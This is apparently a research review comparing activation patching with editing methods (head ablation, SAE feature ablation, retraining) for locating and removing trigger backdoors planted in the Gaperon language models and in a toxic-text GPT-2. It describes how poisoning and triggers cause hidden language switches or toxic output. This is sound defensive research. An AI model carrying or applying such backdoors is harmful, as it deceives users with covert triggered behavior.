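Restoring the output of the MLP in layer 31, the last layer, recovered 62% of the gap, the largest effect of any single component. Kulumba and colleagues describe this MLP as where the model turns the hidden signal into French logits. Lasnier and colleagues ranked only attention heads, so their list could not include it.

A large effect here doesn't mean that the backdoor is in this MLP. The MLP's output depends on everything the earlier layers have passed on, and it feeds directly into the model's choice of the next token. Kulumba and colleagues think that the MLP handles the trigger's signal and ordinary French in the same way. If so, editing it to remove the backdoor could also affect the model's ordinary French.

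The attention heads in layer 17 had the second-largest effect, at 22%. This fits the earlier study, where a head in that layer ranked high for both triggers. The effect varied widely between prompts, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and the researchers couldn't establish what the layer does. They add the two largest effects to get 84% and attribute the remaining 16% to many small contributions and interactions. But the 84% leaves out the negative effects of the MLPs in between.

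### A bottleneck at the last position

Kulumba and colleagues tested whether the backdoor needs the last position by overwriting the residual stream there with its corrupted version in triggered runs, one layer at a time. Mitigation was above 100% at every layer. When they repeated the test at three layers with common English words instead of noise, mitigation was around 95%. They call the last position a serial bottleneck because everything the trigger does has to pass through it.

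This result is most informative in the middle layers. At the final layer, as with recovery, it would be the same for any behavior. In the first few layers, overwriting the last position amounts to deleting the trigger's ninth token, and an incomplete phrase may not work as a trigger. In the middle layers, the states at the other eight tokens are intact, and later attention heads could in principle read the signal from them again, but they don't do so to any useful extent.

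The bottleneck identifies a position to edit but not a layer. Patching that position mitigates the backdoor almost completely at every layer, so the results give no reason to prefer layer 10 to layer 25. They also don't show which part of the state to change, and overwriting all of it can damage the model's ordinary output.

The researchers also corrupted the trigger's nine positions separately from layer 28 onwards, and only the ninth mattered. Corrupting the first eight together had almost no effect, while also corrupting the ninth raised mitigation to about 108%. This shows that the first eight positions are no longer needed by the last four layers. The test didn't cover earlier layers, so it doesn't show when they stop being needed.

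Another experiment raises the possibility that the signal does not fully reach the last position until after layer 7. An attention head reads other positions through stored vectors called keys and values. Kulumba and colleagues set these vectors to zero at the trigger tokens over different ranges of layers. Blocking only the latest layers had no effect on the French signal, but the signal weakened as they extended the block back towards layer 17. They identify layers 0 and 17 as the critical ones. If the signal has fully reached the last position by layer 7, it is unclear why blocking layer 17 would still matter. Attention at that layer may just be reading the ninth token, which is itself the last position.

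These results are all for the French trigger. Kulumba and colleagues' patching curves for the German trigger were too noisy to interpret, which they attribute to the small amount of German in the training data. But the 8B model switches to German on 98.3% of test documents, and Lasnier and colleagues obtained clean maps of the German trigger in the same model. The noise may therefore come partly from how Kulumba and colleagues corrupted the trigger and scored the output.

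## How do the corruption method, token position and metric change the result?

Kulumba et al. and Lasnier et al. differed in how they corrupted the Latin trigger, which token positions they patched and how they scored the output. Each of these choices can change which part of the model appears to carry the backdoor.

Zhang and Nanda gave the main early warning that the corruption method and metric can affect localization. They varied both on tasks such as factual recall and arithmetic, in models of up to six billion parameters, and the components that stood out often changed. The top-ranked location may therefore be a poor guide to where to edit, because its rank may depend on the method used.

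### Four replacements for the trigger

The replacement needs the same length as the nine-token trigger, so that each position in one run has a counterpart in the other. The Gaperon researchers used four kinds:

- Gaussian noise, which puts random numbers in place of each trigger token's embedding. The formula is e = σ(E) · N(0, I), where σ(E) is the standard deviation of the model's real embeddings.
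- Common English words such as "the", "of" and "and", drawn at random from a list of 50.
- The same nine tokens in a random order.
- Fake triggers, which are ten other Latin phrases with the same number of tokens in each word.

Kulumba and colleagues used the first two to make their corrupted runs and the scrambled tokens as a control. Lasnier and colleagues used the fake triggers.

Patching can only reveal what differs between the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Copying states between these runs identifies the parts of the model that distinguish the two people. It misses the parts that detect a political leader or detect that the answer should be a country, because those parts do the same thing in both runs.

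By the same logic, a map made with fake triggers will leave out a component that reacts to any Latin phrase. Noise and common words remove the Latin, the particular tokens and their order together, so the resulting map can include components that react to Latin in general. Fake triggers are more useful for removing a backdoor, because an edit has to stop the planted phrase from working without changing how the model handles other Latin text.

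The corruption method also changes the size of an effect, but the direction of the change varies. When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, Zhang and Nanda found a clear peak around layer 16 if they corrupted the subject with noise, two to five times as high as when they swapped the subject for a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum. But when GPT-J did addition and subtraction, replacing the numbers gave the sharper peak, by a factor of up to four. So one can't correct a noise-based map by assuming that noise always exaggerates effects.

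The strength of the noise also affects which connections appear important. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that the set of important connections in GPT-2 small changed as they varied the noise from 0.01 to 5. They used a fast approximation to patching, which adds errors, but even with exact patching, a connection's score typically varied by about half its average from one prompt to the next.

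### The same state at layer 3

Kulumba and colleagues worried about using noise as their corruption method because in 6 of 10 test cases it had made the model produce repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags instead of English. To check that choice, they repeated part of the analysis with common words in place of noise, running 30 prompts under both methods with five random draws for each.

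From layer 7 onwards, restoring the last position gave recoveries within about 3 percentage points of each other across corruption methods. At layer 3, recovery was 1% with noise and 47% with common words.

The restored state came from the same triggered run in both cases, so only its surroundings differed. Going by the median scores, the model still leaned towards English with noise around the restored state (about −0.8), but leaned towards French with common words around it (about 1.3). A difference in baselines can't explain this, because a score of 1.3 would still count as a recovery of about 35% against the noise baseline.

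Kulumba and colleagues think that noise at the other trigger positions corrupts the input to the attention heads in layers 4 to 7, which then damage the restored state. Zhang and Nanda had seen something similar in GPT-2 small, which had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with the right name. Restoring one group of heads brought back the whole effect when they had corrupted the sentence by swapping a name, but only 49% of it when they had used noise. The noise had disrupted the later heads that normally copy the name, so those heads could not use the restored signal properly.

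The corruption method affects when the signal appears to reach the last position. Under noise, it seems to arrive between layers 3 and 7. With common words, the other eight positions hold no trigger for later heads to read, so whatever produced the 47% must already have been in the last position at layer 3. The maps made with fake triggers also show the signal there early, by about layer 4.

Kulumba and colleagues' conclusion that "all structural claims are invariant to the corruption method" is too strong. One of those claims is that recovery rises most steeply at layers 4 and 5. When they used common words for the corruption, they measured only layers 3, 5, 7, 15 and 31. Recovery was already close to half at layer 3, so the steepest rise could come before that layer.

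The researchers only partly tested other claims. The layer 31 MLP had about the same recovery under both corruption methods, but they didn't repeat the measurement for any other MLP or for the layer 17 attention heads, so its top ranking still depends on the results from noise corruption. The bottleneck at the last position appeared again at the three layers they tried. For choosing where to edit, the map is more trustworthy in the late layers, and low recovery is a poor reason to rule out an early layer.

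### Why surroundings matter more under heavy corruption

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a general account of effects that depend on the rest of the model. They compare four scores: the triggered run, the corrupted run, and the two runs in which one state comes from the other side. The interaction between that state and its surroundings is

Interaction = triggered − corrupted with triggered state − triggered with corrupted state + corrupted.

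The interaction, divided by the gap between the triggered and corrupted scores, equals mitigation minus recovery. At layer 3 under noise, corrupting the last position gave a mitigation above 100%, while restoring it gave a recovery of 1%, so nearly all of the effect is interaction. The state at that position is needed for the switch to French, but it can't produce the switch when the surrounding states are noisy.

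They also prove a limit on the size of the interaction:

|Interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · C.

Here δ_M is how far the corruption moves the patched component's output, δ_B is how far it moves everything that bypasses that component, and C measures the curvature of the later computation between the runs. If the corrupted prompt stays close to the original, δ_M and δ_B are small, and restoring and corrupting should rank components similarly.

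In GPT-2 small, the two rankings of attention heads had a correlation of 0.996 when the corruption only changed a noun from singular to plural, but 0.509 when it replaced all the names in a sentence with unrelated ones. With the same name replacement, the correlation in the larger GPT-2 medium was 0.15.

This is another reason to prefer fake triggers, provided they leave the model in a state close to the triggered one. That seems likely but needs measuring. If it holds, a recovery map made with fake triggers should also be more informative about the effect of removing a component, which is what an edit does.

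### What counts as 100%

The corruption sets one end of the gap behind every recovery and mitigation figure. Going by the medians for Gaperon-8B, the gap runs from 5.5 down to −0.9 under noise, or 6.4 points, and down to −2.4 with common words, or 7.9 points. The same final score then translates into different percentages:

| Score after the patch | Recovery, noise | Recovery, common words | Mitigation, noise | Mitigation, common words |
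|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 61% | 68% | 39% | 32% |
| 0 | 14% | 30% | 86% | 70% |
| −0.7 | 3% | 22% | 97% | 78% |
| −1.5 | −9% | 11% | 109% | 89% |

These figures apply the formulas to medians, so they are only a guide to what happens on a single prompt.

Kulumba and colleagues contradict themselves about the direction of this effect. They suggest in the text that noise artificially widens the gap and so inflates recovery, but in a figure caption they describe the gap as wider with common words. The medians support the caption.

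A wider gap can either raise or lower recovery. Recovery rises from 61% to 68% if the patched score stays at 3.0, but falls from about 63% to 51% if the patch adds 4 points regardless of the starting score. Similar recovery percentages can also correspond to different changes in score. The MLP in layer 31 recovered about 62% under noise and a similar share with common words, but it moved the score by roughly 4 points under noise and 5 with common words.

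The triggered run that falls to −1.5 scores 109% mitigation against noise but only 89% against common words, so a score above 100% doesn't mean that the intervention did more than remove the backdoor's effect. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) similarly finds that extremely bad whole-circuit scores on single prompts often come from how the score is defined rather than from a fault in the circuit.

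If the aim is to predict edits, the score on the same prompt without the trigger is a better zero point than either corruption baseline. English prompts with no trigger had a median score of −0.7, and a perfect edit should bring triggered prompts back to about that level. That edit would have a mitigation of 97% against noise but only 78% against common words. The 95% that Kulumba and colleagues measured with common words corresponds to a score of about −2.0, which is further towards English than an ordinary English prompt scores.

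Percentage recovery is meaningless when the scores before and after corruption are nearly equal. With scrambled trigger tokens, both scores were between about −0.8 and −1.0, so a random shift of a quarter of a point could have counted as 100% recovery. Kulumba and colleagues therefore plotted those results in raw logits.

### One position or nine

The trigger's information starts out spread over nine tokens and ends up at the last one, so patches at different positions and depths can suggest different edit sites.

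Kulumba and colleagues made their MLP map of Gaperon-8B by restoring each MLP's output only at the last of the nine token positions. If MLPs at the eight earlier positions help to assemble the Latin words, the map would miss their contribution. The finding that the layer-31 MLP has the largest effect therefore applies only to the last position.

Zhang and Nanda patched every head at every position in a four-layer model that fills in documentation for Python functions. Three heads in the first layer mattered at the variable name that the model had to repeat, and four heads in the last two layers mattered at the end of the prompt. Patching only at the end would have missed the three first-layer heads.

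Lasnier and colleagues avoided this problem in their layer map by patching each trigger token separately, which revealed the unusual path of the German trigger in the 1B model.

Researchers also choose which positions to corrupt. In the sentence about John and Mary, Zhang and Nanda at first corrupted only the second "John" and missed at least two of the three heads that copy the correct name to the output. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, most versions of the experiment found all three, but none found an earlier group of heads that corrupting the second "John" had revealed.

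Both Gaperon studies replace the whole Latin phrase in their corrupted runs. Replacing one word at a time could test whether different heads handle different words, as Kulumba and colleagues propose. If so, an edit might disable the trigger by blocking a single word.

The last position also changes as the model generates text. In the experiments by Kulumba and colleagues, it is the trigger's ninth token until the model writes its first new token. After that, the model predicts from a new position, which can draw on the Latin phrase and any French already written. A map made at the ninth token therefore covers the start of the switch to French, but doesn't show what keeps the model writing in French.

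### Three scores for the same patch

Kulumba and colleagues score a patch by the logit difference between French and English tokens. Lasnier and colleagues instead use the change in log-probability of y, the first token of a translated continuation:

Δ = log p(y | patched run) − log p(y | corrupted run).

A third metric is the probability of the expected answer. Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference, and Heimersheim and Nanda also trust it most when metrics disagree. One reason is that each component adds to the residual stream, so its effect on the logit difference is roughly additive too. Another is that the difference cancels anything that raises the French and English logits equally.

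Measuring the difference between French and English has a weakness that matters for backdoors, because the difference also shrinks when a patch simply breaks the model. If a patch into a corrupted run leaves the model with no preference between the two languages, perhaps because it now produces junk, the score is 0, which counts as 14% recovery under noise and 30% with common words. By comparison, the attention heads in layer 17, which have the second-largest effect in the noise-based map, recovered 22%.

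The problem is worse for triggered runs. Breaking one in the same way would count as 86% or 70% mitigation, even though the model no longer works. Kulumba and colleagues report that corrupting the last position can produce nonsense. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the logits of the two answers separately, which would show whether the French logit fell, the English logit rose or both collapsed.

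Log-probability is less likely to mislead, because damage to the model rarely makes a particular French token more likely. But it stops rising once the model is nearly certain. It also doesn't distinguish a head that promotes French from one that only suppresses other candidates. And because it depends on a single token, a head that favors French in general could score poorly if it favors a different first word.

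Plain probability distorts the effects most. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Probability can also hide components that work against a behavior. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the right name had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. Logit difference revealed one head that clearly works against the right answer, but probability did not.

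The choice of metric can change which token position ranks highest. For facts in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda summed the patching effects over all layers and divided the total at the subject's last token by the total at its middle tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Similar subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Three of the four combinations of corruption method and metric favor the last token, one of them by more than four to one. The fourth, noise with logit difference, favors the middle tokens. The model and the kind of facts are the same in all four, so someone using these results to decide where to edit could pick a different token depending on the corruption method and metric. The layer that looks best for editing can also depend on how one measures the edit's success.

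### The MLPs that seem to suppress French

Restoring any one of the MLPs in layers 5 to 30 lowers the French score, which shows that a map can be hard to interpret even when its numbers are clear. Kulumba and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between the restored output, which comes from a run where the residual stream contained the trigger signal, and the stream it is added to, which lacks that signal. Later layers therefore receive a combination that wouldn't normally occur, and because those layers are nonlinear, their response needn't resemble what either part would cause in its own run.

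*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push a model's internal states away from those it has on ordinary inputs. This shift can be harmless, but it can also activate pathways that the model wouldn't otherwise use.

The mismatch explanation is unproven but plausible here, mainly because the drop is so uniform. It would be odd for 26 MLPs in a row to work against a behavior that the model performs almost perfectly. However, when Kulumba and colleagues repeated the experiment with scrambled trigger tokens, they also put MLP outputs from one run among noisy activations, and the score stayed within its normal range. A mismatch with noise is therefore not enough to lower the score, and the trigger signal must play some part.

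Real language models do contain components that oppose the right answer, as the name-completion task shows. Two further experiments would help to settle whether the middle MLPs suppress French. One is to restore them in runs corrupted with common words or fake triggers, where the surrounding activations are less abnormal. The other is to corrupt each MLP in a triggered run, which should make the output more French if that MLP suppresses French. This matters for editing because removing an MLP that suppresses the backdoor would make the backdoor stronger.

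The large positive effects are less suspect. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) looked for interventions that produce the expected answer through abnormal activity later in the model. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons working outside their usual range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where one optimized method depended on such neurons for about 30% of its successes on a grammar task. These results offer only limited reassurance about maps made with noise, because the test can miss unusual combinations of neurons that are each within their normal range, and because Liu and Chen copied states between ordinary sentences.

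### Comparing a poisoned model with an unpoisoned one

Another approach compares two models instead of two inputs. Baker and Babu-Saheer (2025), cited by Lasnier and colleagues, compared poisoned and unpoisoned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and found that the poisoned model's attention differed mainly in later layers, around layers 20 to 30 of 36. By contrast, patching within Gaperon indicates that the trigger signal forms in the first few layers.

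The two methods don't necessarily disagree about where backdoors are, because the studies used different models and backdoors and measured different things. A change in attention doesn't show that the change causes the planted behavior. A small difference in an early layer can also grow through later layers, so the largest deviation may come well after its cause.

Lasnier and colleagues raise another objection, which would apply even if the model and the backdoor were the same. Poisoning also changes a model in ways unrelated to recognizing the trigger, and comparing two models mixes those changes with the backdoor itself. Patching within one model keeps the parameters fixed and varies only the input.

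The results are also closer than they look. The signal in Gaperon-8B forms early, but the two heads that ranked high for both triggers are in layers 17 and 27, at roughly 55% and 85% of the model's depth. Layers 20 to 30 of Qwen2.5-3B cover about the same range of relative depth.

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a method that could make the comparison between models more informative. They take a base model and a version trained to follow instructions, give both the same input, and copy one component's parameters from the trained model into the base model. If this restores the internal state that goes with following instructions, the component's own parameters probably contribute to the new behavior. Copying activations can't establish that, because a component may only be collecting and amplifying signals from earlier ones. In their models, the parameters that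 mattered most tended to be in early layers, while middle layers gathered the signal and later layers turned it into text.

A controlled test for backdoors would train two copies of one model on the same examples, except that only one copy's training set would link the trigger to the backdoor behavior. Patching activations between triggered and fake-trigger inputs in the poisoned copy would show where the trigger's signal travels through the model. Patching parameters between the two copies on triggered inputs would show which parameters the poisoning changed to produce that signal. Both results could be correct and still point to different layers, and choosing where to edit the weights might require the second.

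## Does editing the places patching found stop the language switch?

The Gaperon models allow a direct comparison of patching and editing results, because largely the same researchers who used patching to map the language triggers also tried to disable them. The results agree well at the last token position, where overwriting the residual stream stops the switch. They agree much less well for single heads and layers. None of the researchers reports removing the MLP in layer 31, the component with the largest patching effect.

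### Overwriting the last position

The patching and editing results could hardly differ at the last position, because the bottleneck experiment is itself an edit. Kulumba and colleagues replaced the state there with a corrupted one, which mitigated the trigger by about 95% or more.

This is a crude way to remove a backdoor, though, because it can make the model's output nonsensical. Kulumba and colleagues think the trigger's signal and the ordinary language signal pass through the position together, so overwriting the state damages both. They didn't measure how much of its ordinary French the model loses, and they say doing so would need a new benchmark.

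Overwriting the state where the trigger ends also requires knowing the trigger, and someone who knows it could delete it from the prompt instead. A more useful edit would remove only the trigger's contribution to the state.

### Removing heads

Lasnier and colleagues tried a narrower edit, ablating the attention heads that ranked high for both the trigger and the ordinary language. They then measured perplexity on text in the target language. Perplexity rises as a model assigns lower probability to the text. For comparison, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads and reported the difference in perplexity.

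For German, perplexity rose by roughly 0.2 to 50 more than with random heads, depending on the model. For French, the difference was noticeable only in the 1B model and almost zero in the 8B and 24B models. This contrast between the languages was hard to predict from the map. In the 8B model, five of the top ten French trigger heads were also top French language heads, compared with six of ten for German.

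Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on so much French that they have redundant ways of producing it, which compensate for the missing heads. This is plausible, but the 1B model belongs to the same French-heavy family and did react to losing heads. The amount of French can't be the whole explanation, unless a smaller model has less capacity for this redundancy.

Three experiments could test the idea:

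- Repeat the patching on the ablated model. If other heads take over, their patching effects should grow.
- Keep ablating heads further down the French list. With redundancy, perplexity should stay flat at first and then climb steeply once the backups are gone too.
- Run the same ablation for Italian and Spanish, whose language heads the researchers had already mapped. If heavy training on French is what protects it, these two languages should react more like German.

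Even the German result doesn't show that the edit removed the backdoor. The perplexity of German text after the trigger rises if the model goes back to English, as intended, but also if it gets worse at German. At least some of the rise must come from damage to the model's German, because perplexity also rose on German prompts without the trigger. The researchers warn that naive ablation could harm a model's general abilities.

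The choice of heads made such damage likely. The trigger heads missing from the language lists would be better candidates for a selective edit, but Lasnier and colleagues don't report ablating them separately. They also don't report how often the edited models still switched language.

### Knocking out layer 17

The attention heads in layer 17 had the second-largest patching effect, at 22%. Kulumba and colleagues tried setting that layer's attention output to zero and, separately, knocking out its heads individually. Neither edit reduced the trigger's effect enough to count as disabling the trigger. They describe these experiments as preliminary and give no figures, so the edits may have had a partial effect.

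They suspect that layer 17 matters only for some prompts, which would fit the wide spread in its patching effect. If they are right, the knockout should work best on the prompts where patching has the largest effect, which is easy to check.

Blocking attention to the trigger tokens had also marked layer 17 as critical, but that experiment also blocked it in every later layer. If a later layer can read the same information, removing layer 17 alone would change little, so the two results would be compatible.

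### How to test a feature

SAEs make it possible to edit part of a state instead of all of it. Antoun and colleagues trained them on the 1B and 8B models at three kinds of site: the output of a layer's attention heads, the output of its MLP, and the residual stream after the layer. An SAE rebuilds an activation x as

x̂ = b + Σⱼ hⱼdⱼ,

where b is a constant vector, dⱼ is the direction of feature j, and hⱼ is how active that feature is.

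The researchers first looked for features that recognize the trigger. They compared 5,000 English prompts ending in the trigger with 10,000 translation examples and 100,000 samples of pretraining text without the trigger. The translation examples help exclude features that merely represent French or translation.

They scored each feature by F1, which combines recall and precision. Recall is the share of triggered prompts on which the feature is active at the trigger's last token. Precision is the share of all the feature's activations in the comparison that come from triggered prompts.

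F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A feature scores 1 if it is active on every triggered prompt and never on the other text. Antoun and colleagues call a high-scoring feature a detector.

To see whether the detectors also control the switch, they took up to ten features with the highest F1 scores and ran two tests on 100 short English prompts. In the first, they ablated the features together on prompts with the trigger, replacing the original activation with the rebuilt one. In the second, they steered with one feature at a time, at four strengths, on prompts without the trigger. A language-identification program then labeled up to 64 tokens of each continuation.

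A feature counts as a causal handle if ablating it suppresses the language switch or steering with it causes it. This test is a better guide to editing than F1 because it measures what the model writes.

The ablation test needs one more safeguard. An SAE never rebuilds an activation perfectly, and its errors alone can disable the trigger. Antoun and colleagues therefore count an ablation only if the model still switches language on at least half the triggered prompts with the SAE inserted and no features removed. They measure the effect of the ablation from that rate:

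Drop = switch rate with the SAE − switch rate with the features removed

### Three sites at layer 15

The clearest results come from layer 15 of the 8B model, with SAEs trained on text in which 1% of examples contained a trigger. All three sites had features that detected triggers almost perfectly, but only the residual stream had features that controlled the switch.

| Site | Best F1 | French switch rate after ablation | German switch rate after ablation | Best rate of French from steering |
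|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 1.00 | 96–100% | 95–96% | 2% |
| MLP output | 1.00 | 97–98% | 90–97% | 2% |
| Residual stream | 1.00 | 3% and 28% | 0% and 0% | 89% |

The ranges for attention and MLP cover four SAEs each. The residual stream has two figures per language because two of its four SAEs failed the validity rule. Inserting either one reduced the French switch rate to 0% before the researchers removed any features. Without the rule, they could have mistaken the effect of poor reconstruction for an effect of removing features.

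Ablation cut the switch rate from 92% to 0% in the best German run and from 82% to 3% in the best French run. After ablation, 89% of the continuations in that French run were in English, so the model mostly went back to the language of the prompt. In the other valid French run, 28% of continuations were still in French, 47% were in English, and the program labeled the remaining quarter as neither.

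These language labels are only a limited check for collateral damage, because they don't measure the quality of the English or whether the edited model could still write French when asked. Others could test this, since almanach's public *Gaperon Scope* collection includes 8B SAEs for all three sites at layers 15 and 26.

The gap between features that detect an input and features that control the output also appears outside backdoors. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguished features that respond to particular input tokens from features that make particular output tokens more likely. In the Gemma 2 models, few features did both. Filtering out features with little effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective. Picking candidates by F1, as in the Gaperon study, may therefore miss some of the best features to edit.

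The results at layer 15 agree with the patching map, where the trigger's signal has already reached the last position by that layer and the middle MLPs add nothing to it. A feature in layer 15's MLP output can therefore respond to the trigger without the language switch depending on it.

But this is an easy test of the map, because editing the whole residual stream should give more control over almost any behavior than editing one layer's addition to it. A harder test would edit features in the components that patching ranked highest. In the 8B model, Antoun and colleagues trained attention and MLP SAEs only at layers 15 and 26, so these SAEs didn't cover the early attention layers, the attention in layer 17 or the MLP in layer 31.

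### When the detector score picks the wrong layer

In the 1B model, F1 would have been a bad way to choose a layer. With SAEs trained on the ordinary pretraining mix, the best German detector at layer 8 had an F1 of 0.85, but ablation produced a drop of only 0.04. At layer 12 the best F1 was 0.25 and the drop was 0.86.

The patching map is a better predictor here. In Lasnier and colleagues' maps of the 1B model, only the German trigger's signal reached the last trigger token unusually late, around layer 12. Antoun and colleagues chose their features at that token, so it makes sense that ablation worked best once the signal had arrived. In a separate set of SAEs covering every layer from 1 to 15, the largest German drop was at layer 11, while French had drops of at least 0.8 at layers 2 to 8.

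This is the most specific match between patching and editing in the Gaperon work, because an unusual result in one would lead us to expect an unusual result in the other. But it is a single case, and nobody predicted it. The strong detector at layer 8 also remains unexplained if the signal hadn't yet reached the last token.

### Layer 31 and layer 26

Editing layer 31 of the 8B model did not stop the switch to French. The best French detector was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but its precision was only 19%, and most of the tokens it promoted were common French words. Only three features had an F1 above the minimum of 0.05. Ablating all three changed the French rate from 71% to 77%, and steering with them produced French on at most 3% of prompts.

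Yet another measure had marked these features as important. Gradient attribution estimates what removing a feature would do without actually removing it:

attribution = hⱼ × ∂M/∂hⱼ,

where M is the sum of the logits for a set of French tokens minus the sum for a set of English ones. The three features were among the 20 with the largest attributions on 68% to 92% of prompts. Antoun and colleagues label a candidate a driver if it is in the top 20 on at least half the prompts. But 63 of the 80 candidates across the 8B model's layers met that standard, so the label does little to separate useful features from useless ones.

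Antoun and colleagues conclude that features this late reflect the model's choice of French instead of causing it. This is compatible with the large patching effect of the MLP in layer 31, because the SAE was on the residual stream after that MLP had written its output, and the experiment didn't change the MLP. Kulumba and colleagues restored that MLP's output in corrupted runs but don't report removing it from triggered ones, so it is still unknown whether the switch needs it.

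The final residual stream must have some control over the language even though this edit failed, because the model computes its next token from it. The three features evidently weren't the right part to change. The selection method may have missed the right features, because by this layer the state probably looks much like ordinary French, and features for ordinary French are also active on the French text among the controls. That lowers their F1 and can exclude them from the test.

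SAE quality could explain other weak results in the same way. At layer 26, the best French drop was only 0.06, while German drops reached 0.73. The bottleneck experiment shows that the last position still carries the French signal at that layer. In one run, ablating the single best French feature lowered the switch rate by 0.20, more than ablating all the candidates together. An SAE trained without any trigger text gave a larger drop, from 75% to 39% for French.

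The SAE design matters as much as the layer. At layer 15, a second design also detected the French trigger perfectly, but its largest drop for French was 0.06, compared with 0.79 for the first design. For German, the two designs performed almost equally well. A failed feature edit is therefore weak evidence that a layer is a bad place to edit, unless several good SAEs fail there.

### Turning the switch off and on

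Antoun and colleagues found it easier to suppress the switch than to induce it. They trained SAEs on every layer of the 8B model. Ablation suppressed the switch across much of the early and middle residual stream, but steering produced French on at most 54% of prompts and German on at most 1%. They suggest that the model was trained on too little German for a single direction to induce the switch to German.

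Some of their own results are evidence against this. In the 1B model, a feature at layer 8 produced French on 98% of prompts without the trigger, but the best French drop in the same group of SAEs was 0.05. In the 8B model, one SAE trained without trigger text had a feature that produced German on 93% of prompts. A single direction can evidently steer that model into German, so the explanation must depend more on which features the researchers found than on how much German the model knows.

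Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, had already run both kinds of test on other backdoors, although Antoun and colleagues describe their own study as the first of its kind to their knowledge. Mahmoud and colleagues tested five residual-stream features in Qwen3-8B on seven backdoors. One backdoor works in reverse, with a trigger that restores normal behavior. Across the other six, suppression had the larger effect in 16 of the 30 feature-backdoor pairs, and induction in 14.

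One feature suppressed 81% of a backdoor that gives harmful advice but never induced it. Another induced a sentiment backdoor on 89% of ordinary prompts but didn't suppress it at all. A successful steering test is therefore poor evidence that removing the same feature will remove the backdoor.

### SAEs that never saw the trigger

An auditor who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger, so Antoun and colleagues also trained SAEs on text without it. At layer 15 of the 8B model, these SAEs still had strong detectors, and their residual features could steer the model into French or German on more than 90% of prompts.

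Those features seem to control language in general, because the same SAEs didn't preserve the trigger's signal. Inserting the SAEs cut the triggered switch rate to 16% for French and 0% for German before any ablation, so the runs failed the validity rule. The SAEs are therefore useless for studying the trigger, but inserting one might work as a defense that doesn't require knowing the trigger. Whether this is practical depends on how much the SAE damages the model's other output, which the paper doesn't report.

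The setup was also only partly blind to the trigger, because the researchers trained the SAEs without it but used triggered prompts to choose the features and measure the results.

### Retraining without a map

The Gaperon backdoors can be removed without choosing a site to edit. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) trained the 1B and 8B models for 20 steps on ordinary English text. They inserted a trigger into 1% of the samples (about 200) but kept the original English continuation, so the models learned to ignore the trigger.

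In the 8B model, training against either language trigger also removed the other one. To control for ordinary forgetting, the researchers also trained on the same kind of text without triggers. Removing either trigger lowered scores on three benchmarks by at most 0.4 points, but those benchmarks are in English, so they wouldn't reveal damage to the model's French. The researchers had also planted six more backdoors in the models before removing the triggers, so they weren't editing exactly the model in the patching studies.

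The shared removal is consistent with the SAE results. In the layer 15 SAE with the largest drop in French output, the same feature was the top detector for both triggers, and ablating it stopped both switches. The two backdoors may share an internal signal that a trigger is present, and retraining may weaken that signal. Neither study tests this directly.

For someone who knows the trigger, this retraining is the baseline a localized edit has to beat. It changes weights throughout the model, so its success doesn't show which layers matter. But Bouger and colleagues recorded how far the output of every head and MLP moved during training. Comparing those shifts with the patching map would show whether retraining mainly changes the components that patching ranks highest.

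For Gaperon-8B, the patching and editing results compare as follows.

| Site | Patching result | Edit result |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at the last position | Needed for the switch at every layer | Overwriting it stops the switch but can make output nonsensical |
| Heads shared by trigger and language | High effects for French and German | Ablation raises perplexity for German but hardly for French |
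| Attention in layer 17 | 22% recovery | Knocking it out doesn't reliably stop the switch |
| MLP output in layer 15 | No positive effect | Ablating detector features leaves the switch rate at 90% or more |
| Residual stream at layer 15 | Carries the signal at the last position | Ablating features cuts French from 82% to 3% and German from 92% to 0% |
| MLP in layer 31 | 62% recovery | No reported removal; ablating features after it changes French from 71% to 77% |

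## Do edits at the top-ranked parts remove backdoors planted by fine-tuning?

The Gaperon developers planted their language triggers during pretraining. In most other studies that both localize and edit a backdoor, researchers planted it by fine-tuning a finished model. Editing the top-ranked parts of these fine-tuned models often makes the planted output less common, but it restores normal answers much less often. The layer that looks best to edit depends on whether one measures the drop in planted output or the return of normal answers.

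### Early MLPs in GPT-2

Lamparth and Reuel made an early attempt in 2023 with two versions of GPT-2. One was a toy model with three layers and 338,000 parameters that learned to continue lists of positive or negative words, and to switch from positive to negative after a trigger word. The other was GPT-2 Medium, with 24 layers and 355 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on passages from books, with 3% of the samples poisoned so that the phrase "albert and james" led to toxic text.

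The backdoor in GPT-2 Medium was weak. Its ASR, which Lamparth and Reuel defined as the average probability of toxicity that a classifier gave the model's output, was 0.29 with the trigger and 0.03 without it.

To find which modules mattered to the backdoor, the researchers replaced the output of one module at a time with its average over text without the trigger. Doing this to the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 reduced the attack success rate to between 0.13 and 0.19. Doing it to the first MLP reduced the rate to zero but also made the model incoherent. Replacing any attention layer after the first made little difference, and replacing any module from layer 9 onwards had no significant effect.

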